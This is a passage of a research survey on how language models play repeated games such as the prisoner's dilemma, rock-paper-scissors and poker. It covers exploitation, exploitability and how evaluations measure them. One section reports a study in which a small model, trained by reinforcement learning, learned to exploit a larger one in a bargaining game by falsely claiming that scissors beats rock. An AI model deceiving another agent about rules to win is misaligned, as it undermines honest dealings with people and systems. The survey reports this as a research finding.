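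The aggressive strategies did poorly there for the same reason that constant defection does poorly against tit-for-tat. The aggressive strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote averaged 1.08 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 3 against each other.

Retaliation works less well in groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in dilemmas with many players, and large groups shifted towards selfish strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this conflicts with his own results but doesn't resolve the conflict. One likely reason for the difference is that a player in a large group can't punish one defector without also hurting everyone else.

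The length of the match and whether the model knows when it will end could explain some of the disagreement between studies. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves in one study and 50% in another, although matches lasted about ten rounds in both. The model knew which round was the last only in the second study. The opponents also differed, so knowing the last round may explain only part of the gap.

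Not all models respond to the prospect of future rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with a fixed partner to games in which partners changed during play, where players could expect less return from cooperating. When partners changed, people's cooperation rate fell from 56% to 29%. A Gemma model's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, a Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions, and a Phi model's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

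The wording of the prompt can matter more than the generation of the model. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting always or almost always. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 still cooperated after mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, the first three would have earned far fewer points with this instruction than without it. The instruction "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally.

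Even results for a single model can conflict. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, and it cooperated with its own copies in every match that Georgousis and colleagues ran. But Affonso found that it cooperated after only 14% of its opponents' cooperative moves. Either of two differences might explain this: his figure covers several games, and his prompts reordered the options every round. His data are public, so separating the prisoner's dilemma from the other games would test the first explanation.

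## The risk of exploiting an opponent

A player who cooperates in the first round to find out whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat risks a single point. Trying to exploit an opponent in rock-paper-scissors can lose a player more. The only strategy that nobody can exploit is choosing each move at random with equal probability, which scores zero on average against any opponent. A player who wants to do better has to abandon that strategy and become exploitable.

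### How much risk a gain requires

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, and each of those losses cancels the average gain from four earlier rounds. A player who never adjusts can expect a positive score over 24 rounds only if the opponent takes at least 20 rounds to switch. The opponent may even have favoured rock to lure the player into playing paper.

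One compromise is to play paper with probability *w* and the equal mix otherwise. On average, this gains 0.25*w* a round but would lose *w* a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Lowering *w* reduces both the gain and the possible loss, but the possible loss remains four times the gain.

A better compromise exists. The table compares average gains against the rock-heavy opponent with average losses against the worst possible one.

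| Player's strategy | Gain per round | Risk per round |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/6, paper 2/3, scissors 1/6 (*w* = 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, no scissors | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The second and third strategies play paper equally often, but the third gains more and risks less. Scissors does badly against an opponent who favours rock, while rock protects the player against scissors, which beats paper.

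McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game. For any ε up to 1/3, the best ε-safe reply to the rock-heavy opponent moves probability ε from scissors to paper and leaves rock at 1/3. It gains 0.5ε a round, twice as much as the simple compromise with the same risk.

### Restricted Nash responses

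How much risk a player should accept depends on how much it trusts its model of the opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) represents this trust as the probability *c* with which the opponent must follow the model in a modified game. The rest of the time, the opponent can play however it likes. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. If *c* is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and if *c* is 1, it is a best response to the model.

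An opponent who is free to choose will do as much damage as possible. In a game with a value of zero, the player therefore maximizes

*c* × (gain against the model) − (1 − *c*) × (exploitability)

The method also gains as much against the model as its level of risk allows. Any strategy that gained more without being more exploitable would score higher under this formula, and the method picks the strategy with the highest score.

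For the rock-heavy opponent, the answer changes at two levels of trust:

- If *c* is below 2/3, the player should use the equal mix.
- If *c* is between 2/3 and 8/9, the player should play rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3.
- If *c* is above 8/9, the player should always play paper.

When the player's confidence in the model is below 2/3, the opponent can play enough paper and scissors to make all three moves equally likely overall, which leaves nothing to exploit. A player who is only 60% confident should therefore ignore the model, even though it predicts a large bias.

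Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built models of seven poker programs, then calculated an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response to each. Two of the programs, A60 and A80, were known to be very weak. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

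| Player | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 78 |
| Best response to A80 | −557 | 1,048 | −148 |
| Restricted response to A80 | 22 | 293 | 46 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 41 | 56 |

Each best response won a lot from the program it targeted and lost heavily to most of the others. A60 was so weak that the near-equilibrium program beat it easily, yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. The restricted responses gave up much of the gain against A60 and A80 but avoided most of the losses elsewhere.

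Only four of the seven restricted responses had a higher average than the near-equilibrium program, and those averages include the opponent each one was built to exploit. Their advantage was clearer when a player could choose among several of them. Johanson and colleagues built an adaptive player that switched between four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. Against two outside programs that it had no model of, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A similar player that switched between best responses did poorly against them.

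### Risking what has already been won

A player can also change its risk limit during a match. In McCracken and Bowling's method, Safe Policy Selection, the limit ε starts at 1 in rock-paper-scissors, which allows any strategy. After round *t*, the player updates it:

ε ← ε + 1/(*t* + 1) + (expected payoff of the player's mix against the opponent's actual move)

The limit rises after a successful prediction and falls after a failed one. Suppose the player is certain to play paper in round 1 and the opponent plays scissors. The limit for round 2 falls to 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. If the player then loses the full 1/2 in expectation, the limit for round 3 is 1/3. The worst possible expected loss is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or about 3.8 points over 24 rounds and 7.5 over 1,000. The average per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

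McCracken and Bowling added this limit to each of 24 programs from the first of Billings's rock-paper-scissors competitions and reran the tournament 50 times for each. Fifteen programs scored significantly more and none scored significantly less. One of them, RussRocker4, had its average loss to the strongest program fall from 519 points to 14 in 1,000 rounds, and it still beat the weakest program by an average of 992 points.

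The limit works like insurance against losses. In matches that a program would have won anyway, it reduced winnings by about 4.5 points on average. It can't make a poor predictor good, and the strongest programs gained almost nothing from it.

Moves made only to learn about an opponent also carry a risk. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same worst-case limit to these moves as to every other strategy the player uses.

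### When exploitation is free

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses a stricter standard, under which a player is safe only if its expected total payoff is at least the value of the game times the number of rounds played, whatever the opponent does. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no player could exploit opponents and meet this standard. They later found that it is possible in games where the opponent can make what they call a gift.

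A gift is an opponent's strategy that earns the opponent less than the value of the game against one of the player's equilibrium strategies. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "pass", that loses to the other three. The equilibrium would still be an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, and this mix would win a point whenever the opponent passed. After one pass, the player could risk losing up to one expected point to exploit the opponent and still guarantee an expected total of at least zero.

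Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equal mix earns zero against everything. Getting ahead first doesn't make exploitation safe either. Suppose a player uses the equal mix until it leads by five points, then switches to paper. An opponent could use the equal mix until the switch, play scissors for one round and then return to the equal mix. The player's expected score is −1 in that round and zero in all the others, so its expected total is negative. The lead doesn't offset this loss on average, because an equally likely run of bad luck would have put the player five points behind.

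The same argument applies to any plan that ever departs from the equal mix, so a player can't exploit anyone in rock-paper-scissors without accepting some risk. Safe Policy Selection can exploit an opponent only because it allows a small loss. Without the added 1/(*t* + 1), a limit that started at zero would stay at zero, and the player would never leave the equal mix.

This standard may be too strict to be useful for language models, because their ordinary play is often already exploitable. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, under which trying to exploit an opponent must not make a player more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

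### When both players predict

So far only one player has been modeling its opponent. If both do, each player can adapt in a way that makes the other's prediction wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, one player notices that the other favors rock and switches to paper, the other notices the paper and switches to scissors, and the first switches to rock. The two players can't both predict each other's next move correctly and play the move that beats it, because then both would win the round.

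Economists have studied whether players who learn about each other eventually reach an equilibrium. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reviews the main results and extends them to language models. Kang starts from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In their model, each player begins with beliefs about how likely the opponent is to be using each of various strategies. After every round, the player updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them, taking future rounds into account.

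The theorem assumes that each player's prior beliefs give a nonzero probability to everything that can happen in the actual match, an assumption often called a grain of truth. For example, a player who is certain that the opponent always plays the same move violates this assumption against ROTATEBOT and cannot make sense of its second move.

Even a small prior probability on the opponent's true strategy can be enough for a player to identify it. Suppose a player facing ROTATEBOT gives it a prior probability of 1% and uniform random play 99%. ROTATEBOT's rule predicts each move with certainty, while random play gives each move a probability of 1/3, so every round triples the odds in favour of ROTATEBOT. Its probability is about 71% after five rounds and 98% after eight.

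Under this assumption, the players' forecasts of the rest of the match become accurate. Each player then best responds to a nearly correct forecast, so their play comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. This holds even when the opponent is also learning, because a rule for learning and responding gives a move for every history and is therefore itself a strategy. But a player's beliefs must then allow for the opponent's whole way of learning as well as for simple bots.

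That is much harder, and John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the requirements can contradict each other. Players who choose best responses after every possible history often end up using strategies that their opponents had ruled out.

Suppose, for example, that two players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors and each always sees one best move given its beliefs, so neither chooses at random. If the first player's beliefs contained a grain of truth, it would learn to predict the second and eventually win every round. The same is true of the second player. They can't both win every round, so at least one of them must have ruled out the strategy the other was using.

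Choosing moves at random with equal probability would avoid the contradiction, but a player who best responds has no particular reason to do this, since every move is an equally good reply to an opponent who does it.

In 2022, Thomas Norman showed that players can avoid Nachbar's problem in many games if they only have to predict and respond well along the course that the match actually takes. The exceptions are what he calls MM\* games. To identify them, compare two payoffs for each player:

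1. the least the opponent can hold the player to, if the player knows the opponent's probabilities and replies to them
2. the most the player can be sure of by committing to one definite move, if the opponent sees it and plays its own best reply

A game is MM\* if the second payoff is lower than the first for every player. Rock-paper-scissors is an MM\* game because the first payoff is 0 and the second is −1. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 1, 6 and 2 is not, because the two payoffs being compared are both 2.

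### The extension to language models

The theorem of Kalai and Lehrer requires players to choose the best response to their beliefs, which language models don't reliably do. Kang instead assumes that a model picks one hypothesis about the opponent at random, weighted by how likely the model thinks each hypothesis is, and plays a best response to it.

How much this shortcut loses depends on how uncertain the model is. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two independent draws from the model's beliefs would differ. For a model that gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10%, this bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The bound falls to zero as the model becomes certain.

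Kang proves that two such models will eventually play close to an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game, but not how many rounds this will take. The proof assumes that each model chooses from a finite list of hypotheses that includes the other's true strategy, and that the match reveals enough to identify that strategy or one that is equivalent for planning. The proof also excludes MM\* games, so it gives no reason to expect two language models to converge on the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors. It does apply to the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria there, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the models will reach.

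Kang tested the idea by having Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, play five games against copies of itself. Each condition had 20 matches of 200 rounds. The model either answered directly, predicted the other player's next move first, or used the sampling method. The table shows how often both players' moves fitted an equilibrium in rounds 161 to 180 of the prisoner's dilemma. In the last two rows, Kang prompted each model to expect the other to play grim trigger, and counted only mutual cooperation as a fit.

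| Test | Direct answer | Predict first | Sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 60% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Cooperation | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperation, payoffs learned from noisy results | 0% | 0% | 71.2% |

In the other four games, when the prompt described a particular cooperative equilibrium and the payoffs were known, the sampling method followed it 92% to 95% of the time, while the other two methods never did.

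These results show that the sampling method can keep up a pattern that the prompt suggests. They are weaker evidence that two ordinary chatbots would find an equilibrium unaided, because the researcher chose the list of strategies so that the theorem's assumption would hold, and the method compared plans by simulating future rounds. The score also depended only on the players' moves, so two players who cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma would score perfectly, although each could earn more by defecting.

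The predict-first result is puzzling. Kang describes the method as maximizing the payoff in the current round, but defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points in this game and cooperating earned 3. A model that followed the method strictly would have defected, so the prospect of later rounds or something else must have influenced the model's choice to cooperate.

### Training a model to exploit another

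Language models have been exploited in practice. In the 300-round matches described earlier, two adaptive bots pushed GPT OSS 120B's win rate in rock-paper-scissors below one third. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that a much smaller model can also learn to exploit GPT OSS 120B. They trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by high rewards more likely.

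In the main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. In each round, both privately receive a rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they split the coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time if they are honest about their hands and let the player who values the coins more take all of them.

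The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed copy of GPT OSS 120B with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. One tactic was to misstate the rules. When the smaller model held scissors and its opponent held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT OSS 120B accepted such claims. A model trained against GPT-5 nano, also with low effort, learned to exploit it in the same way, but the researchers ran that experiment only once.

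Both targets were using little reasoning, and neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. Believing the false claim about scissors is also a different weakness from having a predictable habit in rock-paper-scissors, because even a model with predictable moves would reject the claim if it checked it against the rules.

### Fixed opponents and self-play

Training against a fixed opponent pushes a model towards a best response to that opponent. In self-play, the opponent changes as the model learns. Piche and colleagues tried both and found that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play led to greedy behaviour. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

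In the prisoner's dilemma, self-play therefore led to the equilibrium with the lowest payoff. Against a copy that always defects, the model gains nothing by cooperating.

The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better a player does after taking it than it would on average. Ordinary training encourages actions with a high advantage for the player. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

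(the action's advantage for the opponent) × (the sum of the player's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more)

This term encourages actions that help the opponent if the player has been doing well, and actions that hurt the opponent if it has been doing badly, because the sum is then negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model cooperated with a copy of itself and with a player who always cooperated. Against a player who always defected, it lost the first round and then defected, as tit-for-tat does.

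These are average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The researchers produced the cooperative model by rewarding it for the two players' combined total.

| First player and second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
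| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperative model did best with its copy but lost badly to the greedy one. Advantage Alignment earned less from cooperation but lost only a little to the greedy model. When the researchers froze it and trained a new model against it, the new model learned to cooperate. Models trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit GPT OSS 120B but to cooperate with Advantage Alignment, because the best responses to those two opponents were different.

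The choice of self-play opponents also mattered. The Advantage Alignment model trained partly against older versions of itself. In a similar bargaining game without messages, its average reward was 111 with those opponents and 83 without them, which is about what greedy players get. But when the researchers kept the older opponents and removed the added term, every run became greedy.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs with Qwen became greedy anyway, and all three runs with Olmo 3 7B broke down and produced malformed answers. In the robustness test, a new model's failure to exploit a fixed one also doesn't prove that no strategy could.

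In rock-paper-scissors, a model's expected score against an identical copy is zero at every stage of training, so its average reward in self-play can't show whether it is becoming harder to exploit.

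## Measuring exploitation and equilibrium play separately

Self-play scores can't show how exploitable a rock-paper-scissors player is, so an evaluation needs other opponents. Three simple players help to show which ones. The first chooses uniformly at random, and the second always plays rock. The third has learned to beat the counter-last bot and now cycles through rock, scissors and paper, whoever it meets. These are their expected scores over 24 rounds, if the counter-last bot opens at random:

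| Player | Counter-last bot | Equilibrium bot | Copy of itself | Worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | −23 | 0 | 0 | −24 |
| Rock, scissors, paper cycle | 23 | 0 | 0 | −24 |

The two middle columns contain only zeros, as they would for any strategy, so an evaluation with just these two opponents would rate the three players as equal.

Scores against the counter-last bot distinguish the players, but they make the third player look strong even though it is as easy to exploit as the second. Only results against the worst opponent show this. The 23 points also don't carry over to other bots. Against ROTATEBOT, which repeats rock, paper, scissors, the third player's cycle produces one tie, one win and one loss every three rounds.

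### Three criteria for a learning player

Computer scientists met the same problem when they compared learning programs, long before anyone tested language models this way. Powers and Shoham (2005), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for a program that learns during a repeated game:

1. Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a stated class, its average payoff comes close to that of a best response.
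2. Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns about as much as in a good equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
3. Safety: against anyone at all, it earns close to the amount it could guarantee alone.

The program gets a learning period before these requirements apply. Powers and Shoham cited rock-paper-scissors competitions as a motivation, because the winners exploit other players without being exploited themselves.

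Compatibility is trivial to satisfy in rock-paper-scissors, where even a player that always chooses rock satisfies it. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) replaced it with a stricter requirement that the copies' payoffs be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other. Every outcome of a two-player zero-sum game meets this requirement too, since one player's gain is always the other's loss.

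In such games, only the other two requirements, targeted optimality and safety, distinguish one player from another. Uniform random play is perfectly safe but fails targeted optimality if the class contains any exploitable bot. The cycling player passes targeted optimality if the class contains only the counter-last bot, but it fails safety.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects is safe and plays a best response to every opponent who ignores its moves. But in self-play, two copies of this player get 2 points a round each when they could get 4. The 2007 version of compatibility detects this loss, but the 2005 version can miss it because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

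The result also depends on which opponents are in the class. Constant defection is the right strategy if they all ignore the player's moves, but not if the class includes tit-for-tat. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham) therefore extends the class to opponents whose moves depend on the last *k* rounds. The learning period then grows exponentially with *k*, because the learner has to see enough of the possible histories.

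Some pairs of opponents make it impossible to play well against both from the start. Suppose one opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then defects forever, while another cooperates until the player first cooperates, then defects forever. Either first move would make one of them defect permanently. Powers and colleagues therefore judge the player only against the best payoff still possible after the learning period.

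A program can meet these standards and still be better at one kind of game than another. Manipulator, Powers and Shoham's program for opponents with memory, did well in the prisoner's dilemma but noticeably less well in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. It works partly by offering the opponent a mutually beneficial arrangement, which is impossible in zero-sum games like these two.

### The share of the available gain

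A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the player could have won. For a zero-sum game, a natural measure of exploitation is

share captured = (score − value of the game) / (best possible score − value of the game)

A model that averages 9.2 points over 24 rounds against the counter-last bot captures 40% of the available 23 points. Against R226BOT, which plays scissors 60% of the time, the same score would be 96% of the available gain, because the best reply to that bot averages only 9.6 points. Equilibrium play captures 0% against either bot, and a player who loses to the bot has a negative share.

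The prisoner's dilemma has no single equilibrium payoff to subtract, so the evaluator has to choose a baseline and state it. Against tit-for-tat over 16 rounds, constant defection earns 36 points and the best plan earns 66. If constant defection is the baseline, a player who always cooperates gains 28 of the 30 possible additional points, or 93%.

### Regret

Regret is an older and more common measure. To calculate it, take the opponent's moves as they were, find the single move that would have earned the most if the player had repeated it in every round, and subtract the player's actual score. These examples leave out the opening round against the counter-last bot:

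| Match | Actual score | Best single move | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock against the counter-last bot | −23 | Scissors, 23 | 46 |
| Rock, scissors, paper cycle against the counter-last bot | 23 | Paper, 1 | −22 |
| Always cooperate against tit-for-tat | 64 | Defect, 96 | 32 |
| Always defect against tit-for-tat | 36 | Defect, 36 | 0 |

The first row shows a flaw in regret as a measure, which is calculated as if the bot would have kept playing paper against a player who chose scissors in all 23 rounds. The bot would have switched to rock and won them all. In the last two rows, the player with zero regret earned 28 fewer points than the player with a regret of 32.

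Powers and colleagues suggest comparing the player with plans that take the opponent's reactions into account. This is easy when the opponent is a bot, because the evaluator can rerun the bot against a different plan. Ordinary regret is more useful when the opponent ignores the player's moves.

### Estimating exploitability

To find a model's worst opponent exactly, an evaluator would need to know the model's move probabilities after every possible history. A practical estimate takes four steps:

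1. Record many of the model's matches.
2. Use them to train a predictor that gives the probability of each next move.
3. Have the predictor play new matches against the model, choosing the reply with the highest expected payoff.
4. Report the predictor's average score.

The result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the model is, since a better predictor might win more. A low figure can mean that the model is hard to exploit or that the predictor is weak.

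The third step matters because predicting recorded moves is not the same as exploiting a player. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each competition bot's next move from the previous 20 rounds. If a predictor is right with probability *a* and its errors are evenly split between the other two moves, playing the move that beats the prediction earns

*a* − (1 − *a*)/2 = (3*a* − 1)/2

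points a round. The network predicted 48% of the moves of a bot called MARKOVBAILS, which by this formula should be worth 220 points in 1,000 rounds. Yet the bot's most successful opponent beat it by only 18. The likely reason is that MARKOVBAILS is predictable mainly when it is busy exploiting a weak bot. It becomes predictable by playing paper against always-rock, for instance, but always-rock can't take advantage.

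Chance can also inflate the estimate. Uniform random play has zero exploitability, but Lanctot and colleagues measured it at 9.3 points per 1,000 rounds, partly because they took the highest of 43 noisy averages. An evaluator can check for this by running a random player through the same procedure as the model.

### What "opponent comprehension" rewards

Georgousis and colleagues use their opponent comprehension measure, described earlier, to estimate how soon a model understands its opponent. The best result, 1, means the model earned at least as much as its opponent in at least 90% of the rounds.

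In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects never earns less than its opponent, because in each round it either gets 6 points to the opponent's 1 or both get 2. Its result is therefore a perfect 1 against every opponent, including tit-for-tat, against which it earns 30 points fewer than the 66 it could have earned. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets the same result and earns 64 points.

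Georgousis and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often reached a result of 1 against the bot that always defects, and describe this as fast adaptation. But a player has no information about its opponent in round one, so these models were probably inclined to defect anyway.

A player who understands the opponent perfectly can also fail this measure. The best reply to R226BOT is to play rock every time, which loses 20% of rounds, twice as many as the measure allows. The best reply to the extortionate strategy described earlier is to cooperate every time, which earns less than the opponent in a quarter of the rounds.

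A better version would measure how soon a model starts choosing the best reply to the bot's actual rule in 90% of rounds. A model could still score well through lucky habits, but not by merely matching the opponent's score.

### Quantal response estimates

Some researchers try to summarize a model's strategic skill in one number by fitting a quantal response model to its choices. The model assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of action *a*, with expected payoff *U*(*a*), is

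exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / (sum of exp(λ*U*) over all actions)

A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. For example, against an opponent that always plays rock, paper earns 1, rock 0 and scissors −1. A player with λ = 1 chooses paper 67% of the time, and one with λ = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose this way, and each responds to the other's actual probabilities.

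*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives several reasons not to read λ as a measure of rationality. One is that λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If a win were worth 10 points instead of 1, the player who chooses paper 67% of the time would have λ = 0.1, with no change in behaviour. Another is that λ depends on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter chooses.

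Researchers can't estimate λ from equilibrium play in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent plays each move equally often, all three replies have the same expected payoff, so every value of λ predicts the same equal mix. Against an exploitable bot, they can estimate λ, but the estimate combines the ability to spot the bot's pattern with the ability to respond well to it. If they calculate the payoffs from the bot's true rule, a player who misses the pattern can get the same low estimate as one who spots it but replies carelessly.

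Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their earlier paper, which covered seven models, including Kimi K2, in four kinds of game. In a bluffing game, they found that each model's own bluffing rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium or quantal response models they tried. They also found a more basic error: a limit of 1,024 tokens had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed actions. As a result, the published profile of Kimi K2 was based partly on actions the model hadn't chosen.

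*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to separate carelessness from depth of reasoning. In its model, a depth-0 player chooses at random, and deeper players respond to a mixture of shallower ones. The study fits an average depth, τ, and a separate precision parameter, which accounts for carelessness, to 30 choices per game by each of 22 models. The games lasted one round, so the study didn't test whether a model learns from an opponent's past moves.

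The models' depths (τ) varied so much between games that they are hard to regard as a general ability. In the basic competitive game, o1 had a τ of 4.74 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.08. In a basic game of mixed motives, o1 had 0.14 and DeepSeek-R1 had 2.72.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a low τ may not reflect shallow reasoning. Defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so players of every depth above zero favour it, and the method can't predict that anyone will cooperate more than half the time. It therefore treats a model that always cooperates as if it were choosing at random. The method also doesn't work for ordinary rock-paper-scissors. If depth-0 players choose uniformly, all replies are equally good for depth-1 players, so they choose uniformly too, as do players of every greater depth. When paper against rock is worth 3 points, depth-1 players would favour paper, so that version of the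 game could be used to distinguish some depths.

### Tournaments between language models

A tournament compares models with one another, but its results don't necessarily show how close any model is to equilibrium or how well it exploits a particular opponent. *GENSTRAT* is one of the largest tournaments, with 12 models, 50 computer-generated betting games and 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal against an anonymous opponent, and the models had no memory of earlier deals, so it was almost impossible for them to exploit an opponent by learning its habits over many rounds.

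The ratings estimate how many chips a model wins relative to the others. They add up to zero, so a rating of zero means average for the field and has no connection with the value of the game. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, at 0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest by far, at −2.56. Without Llama, the other 11 ratings would have to fall by an average of 0.23 to add up to zero again, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.16 would probably turn negative.

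The researchers also ran tests that come closer to measuring the two abilities. In the matches against exact equilibrium strategies mentioned earlier, the five strongest models broke even and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal, although an equilibrium strategy does not adjust to exploit predictable play.

In another test, models played against strategy programs that were either hidden or fully described in the prompt. On five games, the researchers scored the results from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best:

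| Model | Program described | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values just above 1 reflect luck in the deals. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could work out an almost perfect reply once they knew the program, so their losses against hidden programs came from not knowing it. Llama did no better with the description, which suggests that it had trouble working out the reply. The same comparison would be useful in repeated games, where a model can discover the program by playing.

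The *GENSTRAT* scale differs from the share of the available gain. In rock-paper-scissors against the counter-last bot, equilibrium play would score 0.5 on this scale but capture 0% of the available gain.

*Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, a blog post by weyxie, reports an informal experiment that measured exploitation and equilibrium play separately from the start. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on simplified poker games, measuring their loss relative to equilibrium, their loss to a best response and their ability to find the best reply to a fixed strategy. All three models did poorly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet and Opus did well on every measure, but Haiku did not. The post gives no figures, so it shows that measuring the abilities separately is practical but not how large the differences are.

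### Two scores from 43 bots

Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark reports both exploitation and exploitability. A player's population return is its average score over 1,000-round matches against all 43 competition bots. Its within-population exploitability is the average score of the bot that does best against it. The combined score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Combined score |
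|---|---|---|---|
| GREENBERG | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| IOCAINEBOT | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| SUNNERVEBOT | 138.1 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| MARKOV5 | 111.2 | 18.7 | 92.5 |
| RANDBOT, uniform random | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| RUSSROCKER4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 |
| COPYBOT, the counter-last bot | −475.3 | 997.0 | −1,472.3 |

Among the bots, RANDBOT ranks 27th by return, first by exploitability and 17th by the combined score. RUSSROCKER4 ranks eighth by return and 29th by the combined score. The combined score also hides differences between bots. SUNNERVEBOT and MARKOV5 have almost equal scores, although one wins more and the other is less exploitable. The score weights return and exploitability equally, which Lanctot and colleagues present as a simple choice that others could change.

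A longer memory can raise an algorithm's return but also make it easier to exploit. The researchers tested algorithms designed to minimize regret separately for each recent history. Extending the memory of the one with the best combined score from one round to two raised its return only from 168 to 174, but increased its exploitability from 48 to 100.

The language-model result is now of historical interest, since the four Chinchilla models date from 2022. They were not trained for the task. They read the history and predicted the bot's next move, and a program then played the move that beats the predicted one. The result therefore measures only how well the models predicted the bot's moves.

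Even the smallest model, with 400 million parameters, beat the counter-last bot by 981 points, and the largest, with 70 billion, beat it by 979. Larger models mostly improved by losing less to strong bots. Between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions, population return barely changed, from 199 to 201, while exploitability fell from 165 to 46. Average winnings alone would not have shown this drop in exploitability.

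The true exploitability of all four models is 1,000. Each chose its moves without randomness, so an opponent with a copy of the model could have calculated every move in advance and won every round. The figure of 46 means only that none of the 43 bots could do so. Lanctot and colleagues also trained learning programs to exploit each bot individually. On average, the best opponent in the population won about 75% as much as the best of these programs.

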